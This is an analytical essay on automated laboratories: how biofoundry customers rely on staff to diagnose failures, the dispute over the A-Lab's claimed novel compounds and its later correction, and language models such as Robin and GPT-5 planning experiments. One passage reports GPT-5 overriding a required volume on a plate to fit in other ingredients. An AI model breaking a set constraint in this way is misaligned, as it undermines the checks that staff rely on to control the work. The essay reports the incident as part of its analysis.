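| Close fit | 10 seconds | 42 °C | 41.6 °C |
| Air gap | 60 seconds | 42 °C | 24 °C |

The log would show 42 °C in both cases because the sensor is in the heater. An engineer reading the log could truthfully report that the machine had carried out the step. The biologist would find that few bacteria had taken up the DNA and might conclude that something was wrong with the DNA.

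Someone who has done the step by hand can consider another explanation. The founder said that if the first robot run failed, one of his first questions would be whether the samples had reached 42 °C. He could test this by putting a temperature probe in a water-filled well, or by heating half of the samples in a water bath. If only the water-bath samples took up the DNA, he would have good reason to blame the heater. The engineer could then look for a plate that fits better or lengthen the heating time.

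The founder was describing what he would suspect, and he did not report confirming such a fault. He had also designed a biofoundry and knew both the water bath and the metal heater. The example supports Tian and Sterman's view that people need bench experience to interpret a robot's data, but it does not show that an ordinary user would have found the problem or that an engineer would have missed it.

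### Customers who leave the fault to the staff

Logs do reveal other faults that a person at the bench might miss. The head of the cloud biofoundry described a customer whose plate came back with useless fluorescence readings. The system had recorded the pressure inside each pipette, and a sudden drop in one showed that it had failed. The customer had access to these data. But in the biofoundry head's experience, customers "throw up their hands" and complain to their account manager, and the biofoundry's staff find the fault and repeat the run.

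A biologist who has never learned to read a pressure trace has to trust the staff's explanation of a remote experiment, even when every step is recorded in detail. This weakens a common argument for remote experiments, made by the blogger erikaaldendeb in *Automation is coming to life science*, that detailed records let researchers understand exactly what happened in their absence. The records make this possible, but only for researchers who can interpret them.

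Some customers may be glad to do so, but for others the separation makes it hard to learn. One user told Tian and Sterman that he used to open the incubator and check whether his yeast smelled like beer or garbage. If he now receives only a bad final result, he cannot tell whether the cause was the design, the incubation or somebody knocking over a sample. Another said a spoiled culture could set work back two weeks.

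The crop-science founder said that the biofoundry shifts much of the responsibility for making an experiment work onto "whoever's managing the biofoundry". In one facility, only the core staff may troubleshoot, because a user's mistake could put a million-dollar machine out of service for weeks. The rule sensibly protects the robot, but it also gives the staff most of the authority to say why an experiment failed, since a biologist who suspects the heater is at fault has to persuade someone else to check it.

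The arrangement works best for obvious failures. A customer complains about a plate of useless readings but may accept one that looks plausible. If the heater reached only 38 °C, some bacteria might still take up the DNA, and she could wrongly conclude that one of her designs was mediocre. Holland and Davies warn that an undetected fault in a machine can spread across thousands of samples. Bultelle, Casas and Kitney (2024), bioengineering researchers at Imperial College London, argue in *Engineering biology and automation* that automation cannot succeed without effective control of errors. One safeguard is to include samples with known results on every plate, so that the staff can notice a fault even if the customer does not.

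### Whether protocol design counts as science

The head of the cloud biofoundry told Tian and Sterman that designing an experiment and analysing its data are the scientific part, while execution is only going through the steps. He thinks long training at the bench leads scientists to confuse their scientific worth with their manual skill. A speaker in *Redesigning Synthetic Biology with Automation*, an interview in the trade outlet SynBioBeta, similarly says that biologists concentrate so much on manual work that they stop designing new experiments and think less creatively.

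A protein-engineering founder and an engineer at a university biofoundry told Tian and Sterman that they had gone from hundreds of data points to thousands or tens of thousands. The founder said a robot might do a year's experiment in a month, leaving time for ten more that year. A biologist who fills plates by hand cannot study questions that need 10,000 data points.

But the same founder regarded making "a path" to test the hypothesis, and getting that path to work, as a large part of his scientific contribution. A graduate student said they took less pride in an experiment when the biofoundry did everything. Bioreactors, which grow cells and track them automatically, had not had this effect, so the student's objection was to handing over the whole experiment rather than to using machines.

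The commercial engineer divided scientists into "artists", mostly in universities, who care how an experiment unfolds, and industrial users who want a standard result. The division is too neat, but it helps to explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. In quality control, a company may repeat a test for years. Once the automation team has translated the test for the robots, few decisions remain, so the scientist loses almost nothing by letting others run it. A new protocol for an unfamiliar organism leaves many details undecided, so a scientist who hands over its execution also hands over decisions about volumes, timing and materials that may affect her results.

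Mellingwood found a similar disagreement at a workshop for academics and companies. Several DNA-synthesis companies told the audience that robots would let researchers concentrate on the data without worrying about how they were collected. The researchers he observed judged the data partly by whether they understood the method and could adjust it. Each side had a reason to take its position, since the companies were selling services and the researchers had built their careers on knowing such methods. In Abbott's terms, this is a dispute over jurisdiction, because if execution is routine, the facility can take charge of it without claiming any authority over science.

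### Service or collaboration

A facility can sell a service, in which its staff take a request and return data, or collaborate, with the scientist and the staff working out the protocol together. Many do both. The choice does not depend on the robots. Meckin notes that a university in the north of the UK and Ginkgo Bioworks, a leading biotechnology company in Boston, use the same make of liquid handler.

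The cloud biofoundry moved towards service because customers wanted it. Its head found more demand after he set up a "solutions team" to transfer customers' methods to the robots or develop new ones. He compared the robots to a race car and said that scientists at large drug companies want a driver too. The customer still chooses the question and pays for the answer, but the solutions team makes most of the decisions about how to get it.

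Collaboration makes more sense if the protocol is new and the scientist knows things about it that she has not written down. Tian and Sterman describe a case in which close personal relationships allowed a scientist and the staff to troubleshoot together in unusual depth. A facility cannot easily build such relationships with every user. Collaboration also takes staff time that a manager may find hard to charge for.

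Mellingwood heard about an intermediate arrangement, in which a large automation centre had helped distribute small desktop robots to other laboratories at its university. Biologists could try their own protocols without risking an expensive machine, and the centre hoped to build a library of the ones that worked. He doubted that the library would be useful unless contributors used consistent names and explained the conditions under which each protocol worked. So even under this arrangement, the centre and the laboratories would need to talk to each other.

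Nobody seems to have compared the two models directly, for example by sending the same new protocol through both and counting the errors. Tian and Sterman's interviews suggest what each is good for, but a chief executive's account of what sells is not evidence that the resulting experiments are better.

Outside scientists may also decline to collaborate. *Self-similarity and synthetic biology* (2024) describes how a UK biofoundry tested itself by trying to engineer microbes to make a set of chemicals in about three months. Its managers wanted materials scientists to help choose the chemicals, to make the test more credible. They held meetings and offered to put the scientists' names on the resulting paper. One representative came to a discussion, but the scientists then stopped sending useful replies to emails.

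The biofoundry's own team drew up the list instead. It needed chemicals that its instruments could measure, and it dropped those that were toxic to cells or too unstable, as well as those for which its software could not find a chain of reactions. Management had originally aimed to show that the facility could quickly engineer microbes to make useful materials. By the end of these discussions, the aim was to show that it could make a range of chemicals. Two team members laughed when they found that one process would turn an ingredient costing £286 a gram into a product worth £86.

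The team's choices were reasonable for a test of the facility, since they would have learned little from making a chemical that nobody could measure. But the choices also show how authority over the research question can pass to the people who run the robots without anybody seeking it. The outside scientists knew which materials were worth having. Once they stopped taking part, the equipment had much more influence on what the team tried to make.

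### Whether people coordinate less

The evidence from automated biology mostly contradicts Knorr Cetina and Silver's expectation that the problem of coordinating people will disappear as laboratories come to run themselves. In Meckin's centre, software let the design team produce new DNA sequences faster than the old record-keeping could handle. Each piece of DNA could have three numbers, from the centre, a public registry and the manufacturer. When the DNA arrived, weeks after the order, staff had to match the numbers in spreadsheets and label the frozen samples. They also had to reconcile old spreadsheets, because the numbering systems had changed several times.

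If the staff lost track of samples, the centre could not reliably send one to another laboratory that wanted to repeat its work. In the fourth year of the five-year project, the technical staff convinced the computer scientists that this was a serious risk. The two groups agreed that software should link new designs to incoming orders and import the old records, but this had not happened by the end of Meckin's study. The technical staff did not control the design software, but they could show its users how it was affecting the freezers.

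In *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour*, Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues (2023) use observations, interviews and a survey in synthetic biology to show that automation creates and preserves "mundane knowledge work", such as checking, sharing and standardising data. This supports the idea that automation moves routine work around more than it removes it.

These studies don't prove that people coordinate more for each experiment, and none reports the figures needed to make that comparison for a real facility. Suppose a biologist tests 100 samples by hand and spends two hours discussing them with colleagues, or 1.2 minutes per sample. If she then tests 10,000 samples in a biofoundry and spends 40 hours in discussions with the staff, the total time grows twentyfold, but the time per sample falls to 0.24 minutes. A company that pays for data would call this an improvement,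 but the biologist would notice that she spends a week talking to engineers and that a single misunderstanding can now spoil 10,000 samples.

The studies may also overstate how much coordination laboratories need in the long run. Tian and Sterman asked specifically about breakdowns, and Mellingwood visited one laboratory while it was still installing its robots. Meckin expects that people will again stop noticing the details of the well plates once they have programmed them. A facility that ran the same few protocols for years would probably need fewer conversations as its library grew. Research laboratories seldom work like that. Their protocols change constantly, which Holland and Davies give as one reason biologists were slow to adopt robots.

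## The A-Lab: who decides that a synthesis succeeded

At the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders in Berkeley, software decides after every experiment whether the synthesis succeeded, and that decision determines whether the robots try again. In a biofoundry, a person usually decides whether a run has worked. In November 2023 the A-Lab's builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues replied in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* published a correction in 2026.

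The dispute involved three judgements: that a sample contains a certain compound, that the compound is new, and that the claim is fit to publish. The software made only the first, which people later redid by hand.

### Choosing the targets

The researchers decided what the A-Lab would try to make. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) explains that they started from the Materials Project, a database of compounds with calculated stabilities, and checked it against a similar database from Google DeepMind. They kept compounds that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical" because a standard catalogue of known crystal structures had no entry for them.

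They then ruled out radioactive and toxic elements, very rare ones such as gold, and classes of material that are awkward to handle. They also removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted from over 24,000 publications, which left 432 candidates. The robots work in open air, so compounds likely to react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water had to go too. That left 146, and the researchers picked 57 for which they could easily get the ingredients. (This is the corrected figure. The original article had 58.)

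### Recipes, robots and the 50% rule

To make such a compound, a chemist mixes powders called precursors and heats them until they react. For each target, a machine-learning model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of precursors. The first was the most common choice for the elements involved, and the others came from known compounds that the model rated as similar. For a phosphate of magnesium and nickel, for example, the model adapted the recipe for a phosphate of barium and magnesium by replacing the barium ingredient with nickel oxide.

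A second model predicted a temperature for each recipe, and the researchers averaged the five predictions for each target so that all its samples could share a furnace. This made the laboratory more efficient, but some recipes may have run at a temperature that did not match the model's prediction.

Before a campaign, people filled the robots' bottles with powder and loaded the vials and crucibles. One robot then weighed out the precursors, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, and dried the mixture. Another put the crucibles into one of four furnaces, where they stayed at full temperature for four hours. After a shaker ground the cooled product, a third robot placed it in an instrument that measured it with X-rays for eight minutes.

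Software used the measurement to estimate the target's share of the product by weight. If the share was above 50%, the A-Lab moved on. If no recipe exceeded 50%, a program identified which compounds had formed instead and proposed precursors that might avoid them.

One target was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a phosphate of calcium and iron. The first four recipes gave glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they gave two simpler phosphates, and the program calculated that these would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom when they reacted to form the target. One of the next recipes went through a different intermediate compound, for which the calculated energy release was 77 millielectronvolts per atom. At 1,000 °C this recipe produced a sample that was 75% target, and the program stopped.

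The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in the 17 days. The corrected article counts 36 targets as made, 30 from recipes based on the literature and six from the program's new recipes.

The program could change the precursors and lower the temperature, but it could not go above the temperature first set for a target. It also could not heat a sample for longer or regrind it partway through, both standard remedies for a slow reaction. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures, so the researchers later retried all 11. They repeated six of the syntheses at a higher temperature, and for the other five they ground the A-Lab's product by hand and reheated it. Each method produced one more target. In the article's main text, Szymanski and colleagues credit regrinding for both, but their supplement shows that one of them, Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂, had needed only a temperature 100 °C higher.

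### How software reads a diffraction pattern

Atoms in a crystal lie in layers that repeat at regular distances. X-rays scattered by these layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, so a detector that sweeps around a powdered sample records a series of peaks. This is X-ray diffraction. The main peak from layers a distance $d$ apart appears where

$$\lambda = 2d \sin\theta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the X-rays and $\theta$ is the angle at which they strike the layers. Charts usually show $2\theta$, the total angle through which the rays turn. If the sample is a mixture, the patterns of its compounds overlap, and it can be hard to tell which peaks come from the same compound.

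The A-Lab's software analyzed the patterns in two steps. First, it used a neural network to propose which compounds were present. The researchers trained a separate network for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that shared its elements. The software chose the answer by a vote across a hundred versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence.

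A second program checked the answer by a method called Rietveld refinement. It calculated the pattern that the proposed compounds should produce, then adjusted details such as the layer spacing and the amount of each compound to bring the calculated pattern closer to the measured one. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - y_i^{\text{calc}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i^2}}$$

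where $y_i$ is the measured intensity at one angle, $y_i^{\text{calc}}$ is the calculated intensity, and $w_i$ gives more weight to precise measurements. The team trained the program by rewarding it for lowering $R_{wp}$. The training data were eight patterns, all from samples of a single lithium manganese oxide. The team then tested it on three mixtures of two simple compounds, and it got the proportions about right. The A-Lab's targets were far more varied, with 33 elements and 40 types of structure among them.

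A fit can also have a low $R_{wp}$ and still be seriously wrong. If all the weights are equal, an error of 1 at each of 100 angles adds as much to the sum as an error of 10 at one angle. The small errors may mean only that the calculated peaks are slightly too wide, while the large one may come from a missing peak that rules out the proposed compound. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that no value of such a statistic can show that an interpretation is even roughly right. A specialist also considers which peaks matter for the question and whether known compounds would explain the pattern just as well.

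### Why an ordered and a disordered compound can look alike

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, first raised his doubts about the A-Lab on X. Chemistry World reports that Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him to suggest a fuller analysis. Their most common objection was that the software had mistaken disordered compounds for ordered ones.

One example is Mg₃NiO₄, the target that the researchers obtained by regrinding. It has three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In the ordered version predicted in the database, each metal has its own places in the crystal, and layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers that contain no nickel. In a disordered version, the two metals share the same places at random, so about a quarter of the metal atoms in every layer are nickel.

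The layers are 2.10 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In the disordered crystal, all the layers are alike on average, so the structure repeats every 2.10 ångströms. In the ordered crystal, it repeats every second layer, or every 4.20 ångströms. For X-rays of 1.54 ångströms, a common laboratory wavelength, the formula gives a peak at 43° for the shorter distance and an extra peak at 21° for the longer one.

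The measured pattern has no peak at 21°. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a disordered blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, of a kind chemists have studied for many years. The layer spacing also matched what they would expect from such a blend with three parts magnesium to one part nickel.

The difference is often much fainter than this. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and exchanging one for the other barely changes the pattern. In another case, the A-Lab's scans began at 10°, which excluded a peak that should appear at 9.3° if the metals in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ are ordered. Whoever set the scan range was probably not thinking of this compound, but the setting meant that nobody could use the scans to look for that peak.

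The confusion began with the choice of targets. Standard calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom at each site, so the Materials Project describes every compound as ordered. If chemists had made only the disordered version of a compound, the ordered version could look new, and the researchers' selection method could accept it as a target.

Leeman and colleagues examined 36 compounds that the original article classed as full successes, including the two that the researchers had made outside the automated loop. They found at least one of four faults in 35 of them.

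| Fault, according to Leeman and colleagues | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Very poor match between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
| Structure used in the analysis differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Some compounds had several faults. The critics' claim that two thirds of the successes were probably known materials is based on the first row, but the evidence is stronger for some compounds than for others. For Mg₃NiO₄, the missing peak is evidence against the ordered version. Where the two versions give nearly the same pattern, the critics argue only that there is no reason to infer a new material if a known one explains the data.

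The critics also had poorer data than the A-Lab team because they reconstructed the measurements from published plots, and they did not claim that their interpretations were definitive. For some compounds they offered no full alternative interpretation, because they thought the team had to prove its claims. This is a reasonable rule for discoveries, but it makes the critique better evidence of gaps in the team's case than of what was in each crucible.

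### Whether the target was in the sample

During the 17 days, the software judged results to decide what to do next. The article used a looser standard than the software did. By the critics' count, seven of the original 41 successes were targets that made up less than half of their samples. Under the 50% rule, such a result was a reason to keep experimenting, but the article counted these targets as made.

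People had also changed some of the software's readings before publication. If a predicted structure matched the pattern poorly and the researchers suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version. They still counted the target as made if the composition and basic crystal structure were the same. The critics saw this as changing the prediction to fit the result.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, defended the work on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he had no doubt that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of automation, but it does not support the claim about new materials, which needs the same evidence whether a person or a program interprets the diffraction pattern.

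VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Ceder also offered new evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. Such evidence can show that nothing boiled away in the furnace, but it may not show what the ingredients formed, because a mixture of known compounds can have the same overall composition as the target.

The team later rechecked the original patterns by hand, and reviewers for the journal assessed the results. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had mistakenly been in the training data. Of the other 40 reported successes, they upheld 36 and called four inconclusive because known compounds could also explain those patterns. The corrected total is 36 of 57 targets. The critics' 36 are a different list, which included the two compounds the researchers made later and left out the seven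 that made up less than half of their samples.

For the new analysis, the team checked whether any known compound could explain the peaks and compared the quality of the matches. It reports that all 36 patterns could be explained only if the target was present. The team had an interest in this outcome, but it also had the original measurements, and outside reviewers checked its work. Its analysis is probably better evidence than the critique on the narrow question of whether the targets were present.

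The new analysis does not show that the samples were pure, and many contain prominent by-products, according to the corrected article. The analysis also leaves much of the argument about order unsettled, because under the article's criterion a synthesis succeeds if it produces the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues reject that criterion because disorder can change properties such as magnetism and electrical conduction. The two groups could therefore agree on a powder's composition and structure and still disagree about whether the A-Lab had made its target.

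### Whether the compound was new

The researchers decided beforehand which compounds counted as new, and nothing in the A-Lab tested whether they were. Under their selection rules, a compound counted as new if it was missing from certain databases and collections.

The original title included the phrase "novel materials". In the correction, the team says that readers could misinterpret this, and that by "novel" it had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The title now says "inorganic materials". Newness to the platform matters for testing the recipe model, because success with a compound from the model's training data would prove little. But a chemist who read "novel materials" in *Nature* would expect materials that nobody had made before. Leeman and colleagues had already called the wording highly misleading when the team first offered this defence.

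The corrected supplement lists earlier work on the targets, 15 of which it classes as failed. It cites reports of the same or a related material for 38 of the other 42 and none for the remaining four. "Related" is used broadly, so the list does not show that chemists had already made all 38. The remaining four may not be discoveries either, because the critics thought the patterns for two of them matched too poorly to mean anything.

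Both sides agree that the A-Lab made CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate it obtained by changing its recipe. It is the only compound in which the critics found no significant fault. But in 2023, after the team had submitted its article, mineralogists reported that the compound occurs in nature, so it was no longer new when the article appeared.

### Whether the claim could be published

Sixteen people signed the article, including the developers of the decision-making software, the builders of the robots, and Ceder and Yan Zeng, who supervised the project. The same group had built the machine, interpreted its output and claimed the discovery, so outsiders were better placed to question the result. In a biofoundry, by contrast, a customer and the staff may argue over whose mistake ruined a run.

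*Nature*'s anonymous referees and its editors accepted the claim in 2023. Palgrave and Schoop had no formal part in that decision, but the correction includes thanks to the correspondents who raised the concerns. The correction came more than two years after the article.

The journal corrected the article and did not withdraw it. The correction kept the account of the laboratory but reduced the team's claim about discoveries. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, drew a similar distinction when she spoke to Chemistry World in early 2024. She agreed that the software had misidentified compounds, but thought the approach "worthy of high-level publication".

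The old claim that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds" still appears in a summary line in the corrected article's copy on PubMed Central, a public archive of research papers. That line does not mention the correction.

### Running and repairing the A-Lab in 2026

The A-Lab now also runs battery tests. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the robots working after midnight with nobody in the room. If a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem, though somebody presumably still has to come in to clean up a spill.

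According to the team's records, the A-Lab processed 2,455 samples over a year and a half, and faults interrupted about 3.9% of its operations. Nearly nine in ten faults were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The affected task stops until a person steps in, while other stations keep running. Written instructions cover most faults, but sometimes the person has to decide what to do. About 0.5% of the samples, or roughly 12, were lost to broken crucibles, and each time someone had to remove the sample and record in the software that it no longer existed.

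Scientific American reports that an AI agent now interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, but also that people set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. Both can be true if people choose the materials and the agent suggests how to make them, which would be close to the arrangement in 2023. Researchers currently see only what goes into a reaction and what comes out, so the team is installing a furnace system that will track reactions as they happen.

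According to the magazine, the A-Lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people still have to analyse the samples. In 2023 the A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. If reading a pattern carefully by hand took two hours, checking one day's patterns would take 42 hours, more than five people could do in an eight-hour day. A smaller team would have to choose which of the software's readings to check.

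## Robin, GPT-5 at Ginkgo and AutoDNA: language models that plan experiments

Each of the A-Lab's programs did one kind of task, such as proposing a recipe or interpreting an X-ray pattern. A language model, trained on a vast amount of text, can do many kinds. It can respond to a request in ordinary language with a list of drugs, an experimental plan or computer code, so the same model can contribute to several of the seven decisions.

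Three projects reported in 2025 and 2026 used language models to plan experiments. A system called Robin planned experiments that people carried out by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for robots at Ginkgo Bioworks to test. In AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, language-model agents also wrote the robots' instructions.

### Robin's plan for treating an eye disease

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to look for treatments, starting with existing drugs that might work against another disease. Its first target was dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. A user gives Robin the name of a disease, and language-model agents then search the literature (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). Robin drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms behind macular degeneration and a laboratory test for each. Its first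 choice was to look for drugs that make a layer of cells behind the retina engulf more debris, and it suggested 30 candidates after a further search of about 400 papers.

Another language model ranked the candidates by comparing reports on two drugs at a time. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, so the program picked 300 at random. It then gave each drug a strength $s$, chosen to fit the results as well as possible under the rule

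$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A drug with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. With this rule, the program can rank two drugs it never compared directly by using their results against other drugs.

Experts had shaped this ranking by comparing some of the proposals themselves. A third language model turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. When the same pair came up again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts only 61%. This makes the judge's ranking more stable but not necessarily better, since a judge that always preferred the longer report would also be consistent.

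### What people decided at the bench

The team tested the top five candidates, one of them a combination of two drugs. Robin's software analysed the results and proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Robin supplied the ideas and people carried out the experiments, which seems to reverse the roles in Boyle's laboratory. Because Robin produced only outlines of experiments, though, the people at the bench had more to decide than the cloud-laboratory technicians whom Tobias and Wahab describe as working in a "robot-like" way.

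The team also decided what the cells would engulf. Robin had suggested labelled fragments of photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells whose debris this layer clears in the eye, but the team used *E. coli* beads that glow inside a cell, because these were available. Cells may recognise bacterial material and retinal debris differently, so a drug that helps them engulf one might do little for the other. The substitution could therefore have changed which drugs looked promising.

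People also set the doses. They looked up concentrations in the literature and used the highest when they found several. As a result, they tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632, a related drug from the first round, at 20. Ripasudil did better, perhaps partly because the cells received five times as much of it. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer incubation.

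The Robin paper also states that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main text. This is fair for the general strategy, but the methods section shows that people chose the beads and the doses.

Robin had less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. The team noticed that it almost always called its tools in the same order, so they replaced its choice of tools with a fixed sequence of steps. The language models still wrote the hypotheses, but they no longer decided what kind of task to do next.

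### Two analyses of the same cells

The team measured the effect with flow cytometry, in which cells pass a laser one by one and a detector records how brightly each glows. An analyst must first exclude debris, clumps and dead cells, and experts set the cutoffs differently. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, wrote and ran code to do this. It can repeat an analysis ten times independently and combine the answers, but it relies heavily on instructions written by specialists.

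Finch calculated that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues give Finch's figure first, put the human scientist's in brackets, and do not explain the gap. The only difference in method they mention is that the human scientist made what they describe as a minimal correction for background glow.

Clinical Laboratory International, reporting on the version *Nature* published in May 2026, writes that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions. In the earlier preprint, the human analysis and Finch's agreed that ripasudil helped but not on how much. The size of the effect matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for further tests. Repeating Finch's analysis would reveal random variation, but not a mistake that every repeat makes.

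The published study added validation in primary human retinal cells, meaning cells taken from donors, according to *Robin*, a summary from the company Edison Scientific (Ghareeb, 2026). Nature Asia reports that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

The idea's originality is also debatable. Robin's literature search had included a paper showing that Y-27632 helps some donated human cells engulf more, and other researchers had suggested this class of drug for different retinal diseases. Robin's contribution was to connect these findings to the dry form of macular degeneration. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, says he was pleased that critics called the idea obvious in retrospect, because it meant that people found it believable. Silvia Finnemann, a retina researcher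 whose work the preprint cites, co-wrote the published paper, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), so a specialist who can answer questions about the biology now backs the claim.

### GPT-5's six rounds at Ginkgo

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins outside living cells. A technician breaks open bacteria, keeps the extract containing their protein-making machinery, and adds DNA, an energy source and other ingredients. The yield depends on how dozens of ingredients interact, so researchers have often used machine learning to look for better mixtures.

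In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how staff at OpenAI and Ginkgo set GPT-5 the goal of making a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The model designed plates with 78 mixtures each, and robots at Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston made four copies of every mixture. GPT-5 designed the first batch without seeing any examples or results. After each round, it used the measured yields to design the next.

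The project took six months, and people changed the conditions several times.

| Round (as the team numbered them) | Plates | Mixtures | Main change made by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated some stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Began buying ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Improved the DNA and the extract after the round |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 web access, analysis software, more data and a rival group's paper |
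| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | None of this size reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

The six rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures, although Smith and colleagues give the total number of mixtures as 29,527. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates for the six rounds, but Smith and colleagues use those figures for the whole project.

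### From a design to a plate

Before the robots ran any design, software written by Ginkgo's programmers checked its layout, controls, number of copies and volumes, and whether the ingredients were in stock. Some designs failed these checks, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as a principal investigator, scored the designs that passed. Its scores did not obviously predict which designs would do well, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues do not describe a person approving each plate.

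The team found serious flaws in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a required volume to make room for other ingredients, so the wells held too much liquid. The programmers then tightened the check. In the other, a unit conversion error left glucose and ribose as the only added ingredients in every well. The software accepted this mixture because the robots could make it, but a biologist who looked at the list would probably have stopped it.

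Smith and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of designs were flawed. This figure covers only plates the robots ran, so it leaves out designs the software had already rejected. It also leaves out any mistake that produced plausible results.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot programs, and the team deliberately limited GPT-5 to choosing what went into the wells. This kept the model from having to debug robot code and left the automation team to translate its choices into machine steps.

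### The work that staff did

Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. This fairly describes the handling of a typical plate once GPT-5 had designed it, but the whole project required much more human work. Staff grew the bacteria, made the extract, purified protein for calibration and mixed the stock solutions. Six people helped monitor the laboratory remotely. Of the paper's 52 authors, 46 were affiliated with Ginkgo.

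Ginkgo's staff also did repair work that no one could have planned. GPT-5's early notes recorded that copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, but people had to handle the liquids to fix the problem. The staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

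The laboratory's workload also affected the experiments. Most plates were meant to incubate for 20 hours, but some stayed in for up to 30 when the facility was busy. Others got six hours with shaking, depending on which machine was free. GPT-5 did not receive the actual times until round 3. Before then, it could have mistaken an effect of incubation for an effect of the mixture.

### Where the 40% saving came from

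The headline result is a cost of $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698. The calculation is

$$\text{cost per gram} = \frac{\text{cost per litre}}{\text{grams of protein per litre}}$$

The baseline came from a 2025 preprint by another group, Olsen and colleagues, whose mixture cost $1,676 per litre and yielded about 2.4 grams. GPT-5's cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams at an implied cost of about $1,283 per litre. The cost per litre fell by about 23% and the yield rose by 27%.

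Extract and DNA made up over 90% of the baseline's cost. Ginkgo's standard reaction used less of both, with 25% extract instead of 30% and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. The other ingredients had cost only about $143 per litre, so most of the $393 drop must have come from using less extract and DNA. According to the methods, the robots normally added the same volume of each to every well, so GPT-5 was not adjusting them from one mixture to the next. The main text does not identify who chose the lower amounts.

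GPT-5 has a better claim to credit for the higher yield, because it found mixtures that did well with less extract. But the largest improvement came in round 3, when the model gained web access and analysis software and could read the rival paper. The team also introduced improved extract and DNA in that round, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. There is some evidence that the model did more than copy. Before it had seen the rival paper, it suggested several cheap ingredients that turned out to be important there.

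The comparison has other weaknesses. Smith and colleagues took the baseline from published figures rather than testing both mixtures side by side. Staff chose which of GPT-5's mixtures to retest, and the $422 figure comes from small tubes they prepared by hand. In the plates that the robots used, the same mixture yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, against roughly 0.25 for the baseline. Another of the model's mixtures averaged 0.72 in plates, but its results varied widely. When the team tried a third mixture on twelve other proteins, only six were produced in large enough amounts to see on a standard gel.

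The team also did not test another method, such as Bayesian optimisation, with the same robots over the same six months. The results show that GPT-5 can run a productive search, but not that it searches better than older software. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast summary, *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's Jason Kelly attributes the success to running experiments around the clock and sharing data, rather than to the model being smarter than scientists.

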